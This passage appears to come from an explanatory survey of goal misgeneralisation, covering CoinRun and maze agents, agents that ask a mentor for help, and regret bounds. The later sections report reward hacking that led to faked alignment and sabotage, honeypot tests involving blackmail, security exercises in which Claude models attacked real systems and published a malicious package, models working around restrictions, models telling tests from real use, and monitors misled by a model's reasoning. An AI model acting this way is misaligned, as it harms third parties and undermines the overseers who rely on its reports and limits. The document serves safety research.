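The first row shows that an agent can collect more than half of the coins just by moving right. Ordinary training beat that baseline by 3.6 percentage points, and the full method beat it by 16.2. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the full method's agent went back for the coin.

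This is a good improvement from a single answer, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because this agent practised on the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to find out when it would produce the right candidates.

The method needs images of levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, so it isn't zero-shot. A cleaning robot would have to see a lamp on in the wrong room before it could ask about lamps. The intended goal must also be among the candidates, since a person can't give the right answer by choosing between "lit room" and "nearest room" if they intended neither.

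A longer list of candidates does not necessarily require many more questions. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that after k balanced questions with m possible answers each, the probability of choosing a wrong action is at most m⁻ᵏ. Ten yes-or-no questions would reduce this to below 0.1%. However, the proof assumes that every answer divides the probability of the wrong hypotheses by at least m, and questions that do this are difficult to find.

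### A language model as the judge

A person might not think of the right question, or might not have time to answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, for this job. They used the maze in which a mouse looks for cheese, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in a region at the top right.

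After 50 million training steps, the researchers showed GPT-4 records of the mouse's behaviour and asked how its goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it as the reward for the last 25 million steps, in the original mazes.

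The extra reward improved test performance for seven sizes of the cheese region and made no difference for three others. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same thing in the training mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory also observe that the agent always learned a location rather than the look of the cheese, whichever reward they used, so the feedback reduced the failure but did not give the agent quite the intended goal.

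Much now depends on the judge:

- GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would have got about 50%. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so it was a better judge than player. Current models are much more capable, and these figures say little about them.
- It preferred the second run of a pair in 56% of cases and the first in 43%. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
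- When the reward model strongly preferred one run, GPT-4's own label agreed at least 95% of the time. This measures agreement with GPT-4, so the reward model may have copied its mistakes.

GPT-4 also suggested many other possible problems, such as moving walls and fake cheese, but the researchers acted only on the problem they already knew about. Their prompt also gave the cheese as the goal. People therefore supplied the information that separated the two goals, and GPT-4 applied it to many more runs than they would have wanted to check.

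### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

An agent can also ask for help during deployment when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. The mentor was a second agent that had been trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step.

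The researchers compared several signals for deciding when the agent should ask for help. They recorded each signal's usual values in the training levels and set thresholds from those values. With the action-based signals, a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The researchers could then compare how often agents that asked equally often got the coin.

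| When the agent asks | Result for the same share of steps |
|---|---|
| It is undecided between actions (five measures) | Better than never asking; little difference between the five |
| An anomaly detector finds the screen image unusual | Barely better than the action measures |
| The detector finds the agent's internal features unusual | Clearly better than the action measures |
| At random | About as good as the detector with internal features |
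| A controller trained on the test levels decides | Far better than all the others |

Every method helped, even when the agent rarely asked. But none of the practical signals clearly beat asking at random, which uses no information about the situation.

The agent usually asked for help when it had already reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it passed the coin. The action measures show how uncertain the agent is about which action to take, and an agent whose goal is to move right has no reason to be uncertain when it meets a coin, even though that goal is wrong. Random requests did better, probably because many of them came early, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

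The trained controllers are not a practical method, since they learned from the test levels, but they help explain the failure. The controller that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, no signal computed from those features could show that the coin had moved.

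The result also holds outside CoinRun. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking was again competitive. Replacing the method's rule for asking with one trained on the test environment substantially improved results in ten environments. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the simplicity of the usual rules, most of which compare a single score with a threshold.

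### When asking for help provably works

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes without asking for help forever. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor. Its regret is

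(mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds) − (agent's probability of doing so).

**Local generalisation** is the assumption that a mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × (distance between x and x′), where L is a constant.

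This alone isn't enough. They prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In an invented example with L = 1, situations are points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own safe action, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action has an average 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time there. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

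The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. To make mistakes rare, the agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks when no earlier situation close enough to the current one supports the action it is about to take. An earlier situation counts only if the agent asked for this same reason and the mentor chose that action.

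With two actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T.

Here d measures the complexity of the class of policies and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The number σ, between 0 and 1, limits how concentrated the situations can be by requiring that no set of situations be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's therefore goes to zero as T grows, even though there are more rounds in which something could go wrong.

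The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also goes to zero, roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the rate to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many times longer the agent would have to run to halve the share, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
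|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 million | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4 trillion | 4 million |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so a robot that works from images could ask for help almost all the time and still satisfy the bound. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of requests.

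### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot can avoid most catastrophes by never leaving its charger, so the 2025 result also covers reward, in environments where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same place and act separately. If the agent falls down a staircase on the first day, its regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned afterwards.

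The proof needs no new algorithm. If an algorithm keeps the total added risk below R for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, its total reward over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. For 10,000 steps and R = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 100 out of a possible 10,000. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. According to Plaut and colleagues, the only two earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one.

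The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor who goes to lit rooms would teach the robot to do the same. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor always answers when asked and follows one fixed policy.

Without a mentor, a cautious agent can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies irreparable harm in this setting. It proves two impossibility results that show why caution is necessary and where it stops helping. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but this guarantee doesn't cover deployment that brings a new distribution.

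The assumption about similarity is the hardest to meet in practice. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances between situations correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut names better detection as one of two central research problems, arguing that unfamiliar situations are inevitable and that no reward function written in advance will be right in all of them.

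Suppose the cleaning robot's description of a morning includes both the named room and the lit room. If someone names room two while the lamp is on in room six, the description is far from that of any morning when the mentor went to room six, so the robot asks before driving there. If the description includes only the lit room, it matches those of earlier mornings when the mentor went to room six, so the measured distance is zero and the robot drives there without asking. The CoinRun agent seems to have been in a similar position, with internal features that left out the coin.

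## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It becomes a reinforcement learning agent when developers score what it writes and train it to score higher. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and an action is the next piece of text. The request acts like the goal description in a goal-conditioned policy, so a model given an unfamiliar kind of request is in a similar position to the cleaning robot on its first trip to the ninth room.

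Developers obtain the reward in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run tests on the code. In agent tasks, the model works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and the reward depends on the result. Any of these rewards can be wrong. A person may prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong, and faulty code can pass incomplete tests.

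### Goals that arrive in stages

Language models usually go through two other stages of training before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of human text, including stories about AIs that turn on their makers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses. These earlier stages can still affect the model's behaviour after reinforcement learning, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first goal.

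In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a "model spec", a statement of how a model should behave. Because the fine-tuning examples fitted more than one set of values, two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. This is a practical case of the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe formally.

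Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how pretraining affects Anthropic's Claude models. One of their tests gives an AI the opportunity to sabotage cancer research in a fictional setting. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that in situations that safety training covers poorly, the model acts the way pretraining text leads it to expect an AI to act. As evidence, they found that extra training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target the test scenarios.

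### Skills under changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. They first used SFT to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, to answer in the right format. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and returned a reward and a comment, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts in its input.

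In the first task, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. For a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, the solution 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different one, such as 13 × 2 − 6 + 4.

The second task is to follow route directions through a real city. The model chose its moves from compass directions such as "northeast" during training, and from relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The table gives results under the changed rules, as the percentage of hands solved for the card task and the percentage of correct steps for navigation.

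| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, and SFT lowered all four. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SFT reduced the navigator to a lookup table from phrases to compass directions, destroying spatial reasoning that the base model already had. The textbook attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to such damage to the model training on its own outputs. This mostly makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, whereas SFT pulls the model towards text that someone else supplied.

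The effect is clear in direction but modest in size for the card game, where the better method still failed on 85% of hands. The study covers one fairly small model and two tasks, and the new rules were stated in the prompt. Chu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they changed the images rather than the rules, for example training on black cards and testing on red ones. Allowing more attempts per question also improved generalisation.

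Larger models have since become much more capable, but unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) reported that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Security tests from the same year showed that skills could already carry over well beyond training. Many of the Claude models' training environments were simulations, yet the models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and operated competently on the real internet, which nobody had intended them to access.

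### Exploited rewards and wider misbehaviour

Dispositions, including bad ones, can also transfer. Reward hacking means collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend, for instance by making a program exit before its tests can fail. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were vulnerable to them.

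The model learned the tricks, as expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent, although it needed to do none of this to earn the coding rewards. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversational tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, which a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed.

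Preventing the reward hacking reduced the wider misbehaviour, and so did more varied safety training. When the model was told during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them, but this no longer led to wider misbehaviour in the same way. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to misbehave in other ways.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack rewards. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

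The distinction between a wrong reward function and a wrong learned goal only partly fits these results. Training rewarded cheating, so the cheating itself comes from misspecification. The sabotage comes from generalisation, because the model applied what it had learned on the coding tasks to situations where nobody had rewarded it for causing harm.

### Training on test-like cases and training on reasons

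Kutasov and colleagues wanted good behaviour to spread in the same way. They tested for this with fictional dilemmas, called honeypots, in which an AI can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to misbehave. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot. A token is a word or part of a word.

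| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone made little difference, even though every example closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI reasoned about its values worked far better. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, with no tools and no stake in the outcome. Training on this advice still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. This result depended on the quality of the advice, which Claude had drafted and then rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of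 how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

A low score on the honeypots can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere if training used similar cases. Training directly on such cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such honeypots.

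Most of these experiments used SFT, so they are evidence against treating the title of Chu and colleagues' paper as a general rule. The effects of SFT on conversations carried over to agent tasks when the examples explained the reasons for good behaviour. What a model learns from examples seems to depend heavily on their content.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models remained better than the baseline through later reinforcement learning, but that training used environments meant to encourage harmless behaviour, so this was a fairly gentle test. In August 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to find fixes for ten alignment failures, but it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

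Variety also helped in reinforcement learning. Performance on the honeypots improved faster when conversational training tasks included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks. The tool descriptions probably helped by teaching the model not to treat the presence of tools as a sign that different rules apply.

Such successes may not be typical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose obvious first attempt also did badly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures besides blackmail, in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled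 data and coached whistleblowers.

### Attacks on real systems during security tests

Four incidents in 2026 showed that such dispositions can have effects outside a fictional setting. An outside company had built security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

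Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it diagnosed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

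Much of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, after editing what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

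Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. The table shows how often it still acted against the company in the reruns.

| Change to the evidence | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice that the system did not permit access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
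| An explicit prohibition in the instructions | 0% |

Anthropic looked for causes in its models' training and found no single one. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of reinforcement learning episodes, but it did not become more common during training, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it directly. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many training environments are simulations. The assumption was correct in those environments, just as the lamp reliably marked the named room during the cleaning robot's training.

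One possible remedy is to train the model on deliberately impossible tasks and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic tried early versions of these tasks with Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers trained a copy of a half-trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of alignment tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same point, scored about 4.1.

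Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after concluding, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

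Anthropic thinks this kind of behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. But milder versions do occur elsewhere. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Whether the incidents were goal misgeneralisation

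The looser definitions of goal misgeneralisation fit the incidents fairly well. The models competently pursued the goal of retrieving the hidden text, but they dropped a limit that the task's designers had taken for granted. The intended goal was to retrieve the text within the limits of the exercise and to stop if that was impossible. In a sealed simulation, the two goals call for much the same behaviour because nobody outside can be harmed. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task.

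Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. In most of the runs, the model could easily have stopped. One model did stop when it realised that its target was real, but in reruns it usually continued the attack, which suggests that stopping was partly luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is a less clear case. It repeatedly tried to abandon its exercise, which had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It broke into another organisation's machine only after those attempts had failed.

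The strict definition by Friedl and colleagues does not fit these models, because it requires optimal behaviour in training and the models sometimes broke rules during training. Anthropic also suspects that flawed environments rewarded some boundary-breaking, which would make the problem partly misspecification.

A wrong belief could also explain some of the behaviour. If a model believed that every system it attacked was simulated, its goal might have been acceptable. The reruns count against this explanation for Mythos 5, because stronger evidence that the systems were real changed its actions so little. But it did stop when the evidence became unambiguous, so its belief probably mattered to some extent. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but was mistaken about what it had permission to do.

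A model's written reasoning does not reliably settle such questions. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Apparently the monitor also treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason researchers want to inspect a network's internal activity directly.

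### Test scores without a bound

All the figures for language models in these studies are measurements, and none comes with a proved bound for unseen situations. Kutasov and colleagues state that a 0% score on their honeypots does not guarantee safety.

Developers could in principle certify a language model by testing it on a fresh random sample of user requests, just as the manufacturer could certify the cleaning robot. The honeypots are not such a sample, because researchers wrote them to provoke misbehaviour and they cover only a few kinds of scenario. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Aligned-PAC would also need a distribution of requirements that covers the relevant dangers.

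Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for language models to distinguish tests from real use. If every test contains some detail that never appears in real use, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of tests and still fail in every real case.

The security incidents revealed that Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests, and it expects that the tests still have other gaps.
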